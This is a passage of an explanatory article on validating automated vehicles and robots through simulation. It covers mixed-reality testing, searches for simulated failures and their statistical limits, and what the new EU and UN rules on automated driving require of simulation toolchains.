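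In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests, the error in turning radius disappeared when the real car drove with simulated sensor data. The camera system still failed all five runs at the bend, as it had in full simulation, because it was still receiving simulated images. The researchers ran the driving software on the same desktop computer in every setting, so their results don't cover faults in an onboard computer.

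Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every test, probably in part because most of what the car's sensors recorded was real. Waabi uses a similar method with a full-size truck, which drives on a test track and reacts to simulated traffic. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* argues that ordinary track tests with dummies and props are too unrealistic and too few. Waabi is promoting its own product, but its claim that there are too few tests is reasonable, since software can add a car to the scene much faster than staff can set one up on the track.

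A test that mixes real and simulated elements is still limited by its real conditions. On a dry track, engineers can add a simulated car that brakes suddenly, but the test won't show how the truck's tyres grip a wet road.

### Searching for failures

Random tests waste most of their runs on situations the system handles easily. A failure search instead changes a scenario step by step and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failing. If moving an obstacle 20 cm to the left reduces a drone's clearance from two metres to one, the search keeps the new position and tries further changes.

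MazraehKhatiri developed a search for failures that starts from records of real drone flights. It first adjusts the simulated scene until the simulated drone follows the recorded path, which works as a small paired test. It then makes the scene harder. The resulting failures are more plausible than those from an entirely invented scene.

ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, tried an adapted version for six months. The search found faults in the company's navigation software that manual tests had missed, and ANYbotics made the search a required check before each software release.

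A search can prove that a simulated failure exists, but not how often it will happen. If 40 of the 200 scenarios tried end in a crash, 20% is not an estimate of the real crash rate, because the program was searching for crashes. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the system is safe, either. For example, a program that can only move obstacles won't find failures caused by rain distorting the drone's lidar readings.

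Some of the failures may also come from errors in the simulator. Stocco recommends running the search in more than one simulator and keeping the failures they agree on. This removes false failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but not those caused by a fault they all share. It also discards any real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

### What the EU and UN rules require

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving calls for criteria to assess manufacturers' test results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs and models that make up a simulator. An annex divides a toolchain's credibility into five parts:

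- what it can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces real data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience its users need
- whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain

The manufacturer also has to check how sensitive the simulation results are to uncertain inputs and compare those results with physical tests. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has written technical guidance on how to assess all this.

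The UN rules adopted in June 2026 consist of two parallel texts. One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027. In September, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

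rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* summarises what the draft of the global technical regulation asks of a simulator. The manufacturer must state what each toolchain is suitable for, along with its limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. It must estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. A manufacturer whose simulator omits standing water would therefore have to list this as a limit, provided its engineers had noticed the omission.

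Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal from April, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow some of these to be virtual if they stay within the simulation toolchain's capabilities. Assessors would need to make sure enough are physical, because a second test in the same simulator repeats the simulator's errors.

The two UN drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods, and neither relies on a single pass mark. Japan's representative describes this emphasis in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley describes the same emphasis in the global technical regulation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

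Waabi's score shows why a fixed pass mark could be a mistake. If the rules had required 99% realism, a manufacturer could have passed by testing many easy highway drives. But without a pass mark, the outcome depends heavily on the assessor, and two assessors could disagree about the same simulator.

The manufacturers' international association, OICA, has welcomed the rules. rFpro, which sells simulation software and stands to gain, writes that the rules turn simulation from a "nice to have" into a legal requirement. In the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), however, its advocacy director calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

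Regulators have also begun to discuss virtual tests for other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to base these tests on the automated-driving text, but they still had to agree on how to treat uncertainty, how large safety margins should be, and what skills auditors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). The EU and UN rules apply only to road vehicles, so a company that tests a delivery drone, warehouse robot or route planner in simulation doesn't have to meet them.
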